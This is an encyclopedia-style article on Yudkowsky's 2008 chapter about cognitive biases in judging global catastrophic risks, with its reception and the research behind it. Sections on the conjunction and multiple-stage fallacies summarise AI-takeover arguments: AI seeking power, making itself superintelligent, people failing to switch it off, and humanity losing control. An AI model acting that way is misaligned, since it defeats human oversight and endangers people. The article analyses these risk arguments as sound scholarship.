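# Yudkowsky's "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" (2008)

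## The chapter, its argument and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) is a book chapter about the mistakes people tend to make when they estimate how likely or how harmful a worldwide disaster would be. Yudkowsky collected findings that psychologists had published from 1960 onwards, explained them for readers new to them, and argued that the same errors would affect anyone's thinking about the end of humanity. The chapter contains no new experiments. He was then a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his research was on self-modifying AI rather than psychology.

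The chapter is the fifth of 22 in Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), whose 25 authors cover dangers from asteroids and pandemics to nuclear war and totalitarian government. The editors use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for anything that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would qualify and one that killed 10,000 people would not, but they leave the line between the two vague. An existential risk is the extreme case, which threatens to extinguish intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what might have been. Overconfident weather forecasters can learn from the next day's weather, but nobody could recover from an existential disaster and learn from the mistake.

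Yudkowsky circulated drafts of the chapter two years before it was published. In *Two draft papers*, an email sent on 4 June to several mailing lists on AI and transhumanism, Yudkowsky (2006) announced drafts of two chapters for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, asked readers to point out "gross mistakes", and advised those reading both to start with the one on biases. A later draft, Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), is dated 31 August. He also posted a draft on his website, with permission for anyone to copy it unaltered (Yudkowsky, 2007). The book came out on 3 July 2008, with the chapter at pages 91–119 and the drafts' American spelling "judgment" changed to "judgement". Many of the other changes are similarly small, such as the replacement of "swan happens", a joke in the draft about the lesson of history, with "swans happen".

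### The argument

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that if someone destroys the world, "it will probably be by mistake", because hardly anyone wants to destroy it. Even corporations and reckless scientists need a world in which to make their profits or get tenure.

Yudkowsky is quick to conclude that if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake. The last of the four parts of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book is about hostile acts, and it includes discussion of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs and nuclear ambitions. An asteroid strike would be a mistake only in the sense that someone might have prevented it. But the argument depends little on the word "probably". It needs only that error is one serious route to catastrophe, or that errors of assessment leave people unprepared for the other routes, and neither claim is hard to accept.

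Yudkowsky next claims that some errors repeat themselves. The heuristics and biases programme, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s, uses experiments to study errors of reasoning that can be reproduced. Yudkowsky defines a heuristic as a method of thought that quickly gives a good approximate answer in many cases. A bias is a systematic error that the same method produces. Averaging experts' answers helps when their errors are random, because some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't help when the error is systematic and they all err in the same direction.

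His example is an imaginary explosive, Substance P, which would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. The world's leading authority puts the threshold at about 4,000 terawatts. Asked for a range, the expert is 99% confident that the true figure is above 500 and 99% confident that it is below 80,000, and calls 10 terawatts impossible. Engineers used this procedure in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early and influential assessment of American nuclear power stations. But people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it, and people who say they are 99% sure are wrong far more often than one time in a hundred. Even an expert who knows everything there is to know about Substance P may give a range that is much too narrow.

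Yudkowsky thinks that high stakes alone would not make people reason better. In his view, the experimental subjects erred because they did not know how to do better, not because they were lazy, and telling them that humanity depends on the answer does not teach them. He suspects that the pressure could make them do worse by increasing their wish for a settled answer. He cites a 1992 study in which Kachelmeier and Shehata offered people in China the equivalent of three months' salary. Taken alone, that is thin support for a general claim, since the study concerned people's preferences among risks. Research on anchoring supports him somewhat better, since paying subjects for accurate answers made little or no difference.

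If the errors are common, and neither money nor danger removes them, then whoever assesses a risk of extinction needs to know about them as well as about the relevant science. Yudkowsky puts this conclusion in the form of a committee. Someone has suggested that a physics experiment might end in disaster, and a panel meets to investigate. (The case is less fanciful than it sounds. Bostrom and Cirkovic discuss particle colliders, where most experts put the objective risk at zero and the remaining question is how sure anyone can be of that.) The panel obviously needs physicists. Yudkowsky also wants someone on it who remembers how physicists have gone wrong before:

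- Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to build weapons. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!", because he thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.
- Lord Kelvin showed, by several independent calculations from well-established theories, that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old.
- The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen. They had left a reaction in lithium-7 out of their equations, and at least one person died in the enlarged area of fallout.

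These stories don't all support the same lesson. Fermi had an answer before he had looked into the question, and a colleague who knew some psychology might have told him so. Kelvin and the bomb designers were missing a piece of physics. Reading Kahneman and Tversky wouldn't have supplied it, though it might have made them less certain. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that when an expert puts the odds at a million to one without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, something like 20 to 1 is more accurate. He also picked his cases with hindsight, from a history that includes a great many correct calculations, so they show that able people can fail badly but not how often.

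Yudkowsky would rather have one person understand both the biases and the technical subject. He suspects that a scholar of biases who cannot read the equations could not check the work of physicists who know nothing of biases. The chapter's psychology can therefore supplement technical expertise, but it is a poor substitute for it.

The chapter covers ten topics between its opening and the passage about the committee. The first six are availability, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind; hindsight bias, feeling after an event that anyone could have seen it coming; "black swans", rare events with enormous effects; the conjunction fallacy, rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone; confirmation bias, looking for evidence that agrees with what one already thinks; and anchoring, letting a number or idea met beforehand influence a judgement.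 The other four are the affect heuristic, using a general good or bad feeling in place of separate judgements of risk and benefit; scope neglect, valuing a problem with little regard to its size; overconfidence; and bystander apathy, the tendency of people in a group to leave an emergency to somebody else.

Yudkowsky concedes that there were not yet any psychological experiments specific to existential risks, and adds that there should be. His argument therefore holds only if the errors that appear when students bet on dice or people put a price on saving migrating birds also appear when serious people think about extinction. His main reason for expecting this is that people think about extinction with the same minds they use for everything else. He also reports having seen people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and he labels this an anecdote.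 Bostrom and Cirkovic nevertheless introduce the chapter with that passage in their own opening pages, before any of the experiments.

### Artificial intelligence and the companion chapter

The chapter contains little about AI, which may surprise readers who know Yudkowsky as a writer on the subject. He complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He recalls that he once expected great benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it, and he withdraws an old forecast of its arrival. Near the end he disagrees with Joel Garreau, a journalist who seemed to regard slow growth in a mind's capability as a more mature scenario than very rapid growth. Yudkowsky replies that how fast a mind could improve is a technical question, which nobody can settle by psychologising.

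Yudkowsky made his case about AI in chapter 15, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), at pages 308–345. Its first sentence describes a bias: by far the greatest danger of AI "is that people conclude too early that they understand it". In the version that Bostrom and Cirkovic printed, he then explains that AI is hard to discuss because it lacks both the statistics available for asteroids and the precise models available for proposed physics disasters. He adds that many biases grow stronger when people are hurried, distracted or short of information, so avoiding them matters more as the problem gets harder. He strongly recommends that readers go back to chapter 5 before they continue. The draft he circulated (Yudkowsky 2006) had a further paragraph linking the AI chapter to the "by mistake" opening of chapter 5. The book omits that paragraph but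 keeps its image of someone who presses a button "with a mistaken idea of what the button does".

The companion then adds a bias that chapter 5 leaves out, anthropomorphism, which is expecting human qualities in things that are not human. Yudkowsky cites as evidence a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said they firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

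From this he argues that people will attribute their own motives to a machine without noticing. They infer what a powerful AI would do from what it could do, and he finds this inference on both sides of the debate. One side claims that AI would wipe out humanity, so no one should build it, and the other claims that it would cure diseases, so someone should. This point about bias undermines confident predictions of either sort, but to show that AI is dangerous he needs further premises about how much power intelligence brings and how quickly an AI might improve itself.

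The second of these drew early criticism from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote chapter 17 of the same book and answered the June email within a week. Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, called the chapter on biases "excellent" and then applied its lesson to the companion chapter. He observed that Yudkowsky warned readers not to trust their intuitions about what an AI would want, yet relied "almost entirely on unarticulated intuitions" when he concluded that an isolated AI could improve very far and very fast. Hanson thought that knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can share it. One family contributes little to the genetic improvement of a species, and one person invents little compared with what they get from others through language and trade. A single AI could improve faster than the rest of the world only if sharing ideas inside itself were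 enormously easier than sharing them outside. He granted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely.

### Readers

Other early readers mostly treated the chapter as an introduction to the psychology. *Heuristics and Biases*, a blog post from May 2007, called it "the single best discussion of heuristics and biases" its author had read, though he or she also described Yudkowsky as a friend. *Existential Risks*, a post from June 2007, quoted part of the conclusion, starting at the same anecdotal passage that the editors would single out.

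The most interesting of these responses came from the finance blog Naked Capitalism. In August 2007, with credit markets in trouble, its post *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* recommended the chapter as "a very useful primer" and applied it to market risk. The post quoted the passages on flood insurance, overconfidence and the physics committee. (In its extract, Yudkowsky credits a remark about flood plains to Kunreuther and colleagues, but the August 2006 draft and the book credit Kates, so the blog was probably using an earlier text.) An anonymous commenter objected that investors take on risk because it is in their rational interest, and attributed differences in how institutions price assets to incentives and regulation, with perhaps 2% left over for cognition. The 2% figure is rhetorical, but the objection is fair and also applies outside finance. People may neglect a danger because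 nobody is paid to attend to it, and one should check for that before blaming a bias.

Yudkowsky also reworked much of the material into short essays in 2007, including posts on hindsight bias, the conjunction fallacy and scope insensitivity. He published them on Overcoming Bias, the group blog where he and Hanson both wrote. The essays later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009.

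Reviewers of the finished book said less about the chapter. Seth Baum, in a *Review of* the volume for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gave chapter 5 one sentence, describing it as a review of the psychology of bias pioneered by Kahneman, Tversky and others. Baum welcomed the inclusion of AI and called the lack of methods for assessing expert opinion, such as formal elicitation, the most glaring methodological gap. That is close to a criticism of chapter 5, because Yudkowsky opens with an expert whose answers nobody should take at face value and explains what went wrong, but never sets out a full procedure for questioning such an expert properly. In a September 2008 *Book review*, the author of the blog Bayesian Investor called the AI chapter "probably the most important" in the volume and passed over the one on biases. He found some of Yudkowsky's claims there about speed implausible, as Hanson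 had, but thought they mattered less than they seemed to, because Yudkowsky's argument required only that whoever built the first such AI would gain an important advantage.

Few people now reach the chapter through its publisher. The Oxford page for *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* had 106 views between October 2022 and April 2025, and the text has been free elsewhere since 2006. Ben Harack is among those who have built on the chapter, citing it in *Know yourself*, an essay on how biases undermine the study of existential risks. Harack stresses that people keep making large mistakes even after being taught about them, and that rewards often don't help. Harack's remedy is dedicated practice with consistent outside feedback. Extinction can't provide such feedback, so an assessor would have to practise on smaller questions and hope that the skill carries over.

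## Errors in judging how likely a catastrophe is

### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called availability. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the letter R. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, yet most people guess the reverse, because words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park". The shortcut usually works, since common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

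Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found such errors when they asked people how common various causes of death are. Their subjects thought accidents caused as many deaths as disease, which causes about 16 times as many, and wrongly ranked homicide above both diabetes and stomach cancer. In a follow-up, Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. The errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective coverage (0.85 and 0.89), which suggested that people were remembering what they had read.

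Later research has weakened that explanation. In a news item from the Technical University of Munich, Becker (2024) reports that researchers there found that deaths among people's own acquaintances affect their perception of risk more than media coverage does. Availability may still influence their judgments, but through examples that come more from family and friends than from the news.

Yudkowsky also cites evidence from flood plains, where people turn down flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. In a 1962 study, Kates described them as "prisoners of their experience" who treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the regular small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through is so destructive that average yearly damage rises.

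Yudkowsky infers from this that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody has ever seen one. But Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. Extinction is presumably about as infrequent as anything can be, so if that pattern holds, people would overestimate its risk.

The two findings can be reconciled, but they don't give a clear prediction. Lichtenstein and colleagues identified two separate biases. People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and they also rate some causes too high or too low compared with others that are equally common. The first bias would raise estimates of how likely extinction is. The second could lower them, because nobody knows anyone who died in an extinction, or raise them, because films have made the end of the world easy to imagine. The 1978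 study also asked about causes that people had actually died of, and it's unclear whether its results apply to something that has never happened. Yudkowsky says only that people "may" underestimate extinction, and the evidence he cites supports nothing stronger. Settling the question requires asking people for their estimates, as researchers did in 2026.

### Hindsight and Black Swans

Kamin and Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in 1995 with a case based on a real lawsuit, in which a blocked city-owned drawbridge had caused a flood. The city had decided not to pay anyone to watch the bridge. One group of subjects learned only what the city had known at the time, while another also learned that the flood had happened. Both groups had instructions to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. In the group that didn't know about the flood, 76% thought it so unlikely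 that the city needed no precautions. In the group that did know, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, but this made practically no difference, as 56% of them found the city negligent.

Some change of opinion after a flood is reasonable, because a flood is evidence that floods were likely. If you thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and a flood came in the first year, you should be 80% confident in the 20% figure. The subjects' mistake was using that evidence to judge what the city could have foreseen without it.

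Hindsight bias can affect estimates of the risk of human extinction only through the way people remember smaller disasters, because nobody will look back on extinction. Yudkowsky gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. The warning signs about the seals stand out in retrospect, but NASA didn't know beforehand which warning would turn out to matter. To prevent the accident, it would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than dealing with the seals alone. People who forget this underestimate how much safety costs. They also come to believe that the past was predictable, and conclude that the future is too.

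Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and a former trader, blames hindsight and availability for people's failure to guard against Black Swans. Yudkowsky explains the problem with a bet that wins $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. The average result is

0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $9.80 − $20 = −$10.20.

Each play therefore loses $10.20 on average, yet someone who plays 34 times has a slightly better than even chance of never losing. A player who never lost would be $340 ahead, and the method would seem reliable.

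The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had two Nobel laureates among its founders, failed in roughly this way in 1998. It had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its holdings would have wiped it out. When markets moved in ways that were practically impossible under its historical model, it lost more than $500 million in a single day. The founders later called this a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, such a day would be very unlikely to happen even once in the lifetime of the universe, so the more likely explanation is that the model was wrong.

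This argument about extinction is better than the one from availability because it doesn't depend on which way people's intuitions lean. A long run without a disaster is weak evidence against one that would be rare even if the danger were real. But this doesn't show that the danger is large, since we would also expect a thousand years without a disaster if there were no danger.

### The conjunction fallacy

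In the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

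Richard Loosemore objected to this reading in August 2006, after Yudkowsky posted a draft of the passage to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He argued in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) that in ordinary conversation, someone who offers a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" probably means the first as "bank teller and not a feminist", so people who hear it that way have made no mistake in probability.

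A second experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is a good answer to this. They asked 125 students to bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and a student would win $25 if a chosen sequence turned up anywhere in the results. Green has a probability of 2/3 on each roll and red 1/3, which gives these chances:

| Sequence | Starting at a given roll | Somewhere in 20 rolls |
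|---|---|---|
| RGRRR | 2/243 (0.82%) | 12.5% |
| GRGRRR | 4/729 (0.55%) | 8.1% |
| GRRRRR | 2/729 (0.27%) | 4.1% |

The second sequence is the first with a green roll added in front, so whenever the second appears, the first does too. Even so, 65% of the students bet on the second, apparently because it has more green and so looks more like the die. This reduced their chance of winning by about a third. It's hard to see how a misunderstanding about conversation could explain that, although Loosemore may have been partly right about Linda, since the figure dropped from 89% to 65%.

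Loosemore also discussed experiments in which separate groups judge the two versions, so that nobody can compare them. In one, students gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than other students gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. He suggested that the second group hadn't thought of earthquakes. He may be right, but this doesn't make such forecasts accurate. At a 1982 conference, one group of professional analysts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in American–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone. Even if the second group hadn't thought of Poland, its forecast was too low.

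A detailed story about extinction can seem more likely than the general danger that includes it. Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than to defend against nanotechnological attack from any source. He cites a study in which business students would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on their flight home from Thailand, but only $7.44 for insurance covering the entire trip. Detail can also reassure people. If someone argues that a technology is safe because of five safeguards, and the argument needs all five to hold, each extra safeguard makes the argument weaker.

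People also tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

Yudkowsky calls extinction in the next century a disjunctive event, meaning that any one of several things could cause it, such as an engineered virus, a nuclear war, or something nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to add up the dangers instead of dismissing them one at a time, but the total could still be small. Seven dangers of 1 in 10,000 each come to only 0.07%. Each danger may also require a long series of events before it kills everyone, a point that critics of Yudkowsky's views on AI have emphasized.

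### Long chains of ifs

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made this objection in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), where Yudkowsky's companion chapter was one of his targets. He wrote that all such scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail and prevent the disaster. In an example he borrowed from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, people would have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand fully how it works, make itself superintelligent and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. In 2025 Scientific American published a similar list of four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including control of weapons or factories and the ability to survive without people to maintain it.

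Shermer's objection is legitimate and uses the same rule as the Linda problem. But he doesn't estimate the probability of any link, and a chain of five links could have almost any probability. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Shermer as an example of a professional skeptic who is predisposed to question everything, which doesn't answer the objection. Elsewhere in the survey, Yampolskiy gives a better reply: a dangerous AI could come about in endless ways, including someone building one on purpose. If so, breaking one chain doesn't remove the danger.

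Yudkowsky had already named the opposite error, first calling it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and later the multiple-stage fallacy. In a 2016 Facebook post, he described it as listing many stages that an event must pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination. The product is 1 in 64, and Silver's forecast was 2%. Once Trump had cleared four hurdles, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

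He thought three things usually go wrong:

- People forget that each probability should assume all the earlier stages have happened. A Trump who has already won four stages is a stronger candidate than the one Silver imagined in August, and it is hard to adjust far enough for a surprise that hasn't happened yet.
- There may be other routes to the same result, so that some of the stages aren't necessary.
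- People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

Yudkowsky also cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see how well the method performs before anyone calls it a fallacy. That request was fair, because Trump's nomination is a single case, chosen after the fact, and is weak evidence of how often people who multiply stages go wrong.

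The 2016 post is compatible with the 2008 chapter, though it may seem to reverse it. The chapter is about people who judge a chain of events by feel instead of multiplying probabilities, while the post is about people who multiply but start with probabilities that are too low.

Carlsmith (2021) used the method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, aware of both dangers. He divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before: powerful planning systems become possible (65%), there are strong incentives to build them (80%), safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones (40%), some of the unsafe ones seek power and do great damage (65%), this grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%), and that loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these gives about 5%. In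 May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith accepted all three of Yudkowsky's warnings in some form. He described his 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if a premise was false, and he tried versions with fewer premises to see whether the number of steps affected the answer. But he added that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true, so showing that one method of estimation can be biased doesn't show that another is better.

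In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares objected that someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. This gives about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimate of the risk also fell with more steps, from 77% with three to 69% with six. Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, and that multiplying the probabilities is right for those. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

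People have since made the same complaint about arguments for doom. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin above 90% because survival needs many things to go right. He admitted that these are correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one problem would probably solve others, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue, illustrates the point with numbers. If an AI's good behaviour has to survive 24 changes in its circumstances, and each has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them go well is only 29%. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.6% for each change. Such a high figure would be reasonable if the same underlying cause made them all go well, even though it sounds absurdly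 confident.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the dispute again after the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. The blogger had multiplied the chances that five possible safeguards would fail (90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%). He defended this by saying that each chance was conditional on the others and that errors are possible in both directions. Harms still thought the reasoning was wrong, and showed that the same method can easily produce an alarming estimate instead. In his example, humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year sounds about right. The chance that everyone dies is then 63%.

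Both sides agree on the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. They disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires many things to happen, and about how closely those things are connected. These are questions about AI and institutions, and citing the conjunction fallacy or the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't answer them. Carlsmith's six premises are useful mainly because a critic can see which probability to dispute.

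### Anchoring and fiction

Anchoring shifts people's estimates toward a number they have seen, even when they know it is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether African countries made up more or less than the percentage it showed of the United Nations, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 15 and 45% when it showed 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown and adjust it until it seems plausible, stopping too soon.

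Absurd numbers also affect people's estimates. In a later experiment, people who had considered whether Einstein first visited the United States in 1215 were influenced about as much as people who had considered a plausible date. Subjects usually deny that the number affected them, and the effect is stronger when they are busy or in a hurry. It has also held up better in repeat experiments than many findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of subjects and found larger effects than the original studies had.

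Yudkowsky cites a 1998 study by Brian Wansink and colleagues as evidence that a sign reading "Limit 12 per customer" makes shoppers buy more cans of soup, and again as evidence that anchoring persists outside the laboratory. Cornell University later found that Wansink committed academic misconduct. This doesn't prove that the soup study was wrong, but relying on it without an independent replication would be unwise. The evidence for the basic effect doesn't depend on this study, though Yudkowsky's case that anchoring matters in ordinary life is weaker without it.

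Yudkowsky then extends anchoring from numbers to stories. Reporters who cite the *Terminator* films know they are fiction, but he thinks they treat the plot as something that happened once and might happen again. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence", a mixture of anchoring and availability. Novelists and screenwriters choose details that make a good story, but each added detail makes a predicted scenario less probable.

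The warning about films is sensible, but the experiments show only that a stray number changes an estimate made moments later. Yudkowsky assumes that a whole film has a greater effect, but cites no study that measured it. It also isn't obvious whether films would raise or lower people's estimates of risk. They might make a robot war seem likely, distract from less cinematic dangers, or suggest that somebody always saves the world. Whether fiction explains people's fear of AI comes up later, among the explanations for the neglect of AI risk.

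### Overconfidence

Alpert and Raiffa asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as total American egg production. People were supposed to be 98% sure that the true value lay between the two, so about 20 of the 1,000 answers should have missed it, but 426 (42.6%) did. Asking for more caution hardly helped, since people who gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values were still wrong 38% of the time. Feedback and a long explanation of calibration helped more, cutting one group's error rate from 34% to 19%, though this was still far above 2%.

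Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it gave way, each giving a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges did. In another study, doctors gave some coughing patients an average 88% chance of having pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

Yudkowsky's expert on Substance P had probably anchored on a first guess and might do no better than Alpert and Raiffa's subjects. If the expert were wrong as often as they were, and equally likely to guess too high or too low, the chance that the explosive's threshold is below 500 terawatts would be about 21% instead of 1%. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to switch on a 400-terawatt transmitter.

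Allowing for overconfidence raises the estimated risk when experts call a danger nearly impossible, but lowers it when someone is nearly certain of disaster, as Soares was in 2022. Some small probabilities also need less adjustment than others. A lottery ticket's 1 in 100 million chance of winning comes from simple counting, and ticket sellers would go broke if it were badly wrong, whereas most estimates of extinction risk have no such basis.

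Yudkowsky gives himself as an example of overconfidence. He used to say there was a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2008 this seemed like "complete gibberish" to him, and he could no longer say where the numbers had come from. That period has ended, but whether the forecast came true depends on what he meant by AI, which he doesn't define in that passage. Even if it did come true, he was right to withdraw it, because he had no good reason to be 90% sure.

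## Errors in judging how much extinction matters

### The affect heuristic

How much effort a danger deserves depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. People who use the affect heuristic judge both by how good or bad something feels. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an experiment by Slovic and colleagues about an airport considering new safety equipment. Support for the purchase, rated from 0 to 20, averaged 10.4 among people told it would save 150 lives and 13.6 among people told it would save 98% of 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150 lives got more support than saving 150. Few people know whether 150 is a lot of lives for an airport to save, but 98% is obviously close to the maximum.

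A single feeling can also influence two judgements that ought to be separate. Finucane (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, gave people information that changed how risky or how beneficial a technology such as nuclear power seemed. The information about risk had no logical bearing on the benefits, but people who learned that a technology was riskier also saw it as less beneficial. The link between low risk and high benefit was stronger when people had to answer quickly. Ganzach (2001) found the same pattern among financial analysts, who expected unfamiliar stocks that they liked to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to have higher returns, as economic theory predicts.

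Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Everyone rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage dealt with only risk or only benefit, but the other rating usually changed too:

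| Message of the passage | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk fell by 0.14 |

News of low benefits was expected to make the technologies seem riskier, but it didn't. Yudkowsky reports that the effect appeared in all four cases, but Efendic and colleagues think it was missing from the low-benefit case in the original data too. They also note that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

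Yudkowsky expects the problem to be worst with future technologies, because people know so little about them, and he uses himself as an example. He once thought biotechnology less beneficial than nanotechnology but worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected AI to bring the largest benefits, and it didn't worry him. After he had studied all three in detail, he ranked their benefits much as before, but his worries had reversed, and the most useful technologies now seemed the hardest to make safe. This makes sense if the same power makes a technology both useful and dangerous. But it is only one person's recollection, and the heuristic may lead people who are excited about AI to underestimate its dangers and people who dislike it to exaggerate them.

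Recent data on AI are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments in AI. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating was 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the experts' was 19 and 15. Members of the public who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (correlation −0.64). The correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30), as would be expected if knowledge weakens the heuristic, which it seemed to do in Ganzach's study of stocks.

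But each person rated only 15 developments, drawn at random from a set of 71 that included "AI considers humans as a threat". People could reasonably rate that one both risky and useless, so at least some of the correlation can be explained without bias. Brauner (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, also found that ratings of risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in how positively people rated 71 such statements overall. Perhaps one feeling produced all three ratings, or perhaps people weighed the risks against the benefits, as they should. Many people do hold mixed views of AI. In a Gallup survey (2026), 52% of American adults said that it does equal amounts of harm and good, and a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) also found that people saw both risks and benefits.

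### Scope neglect

Feelings are also a poor guide to the size of a harm, since nobody can feel a million times as sad about a million deaths as about one. The best-known demonstration of this scope neglect comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

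Yudkowsky cites similar results for human lives. Carson and Mitchell described chlorinated drinking water as causing either 0.004 or 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people each year. The larger risk was about 600 times the smaller, but people would pay only four times as much to remove it ($15.23 instead of $3.78). Baron and Greene found no effect from multiplying the number of lives saved by ten. Other researchers have proposed that people value lives on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount. On such a scale, an increase from 10 million deaths to 100 million would matter no more to people than an increase from 10 to 100.

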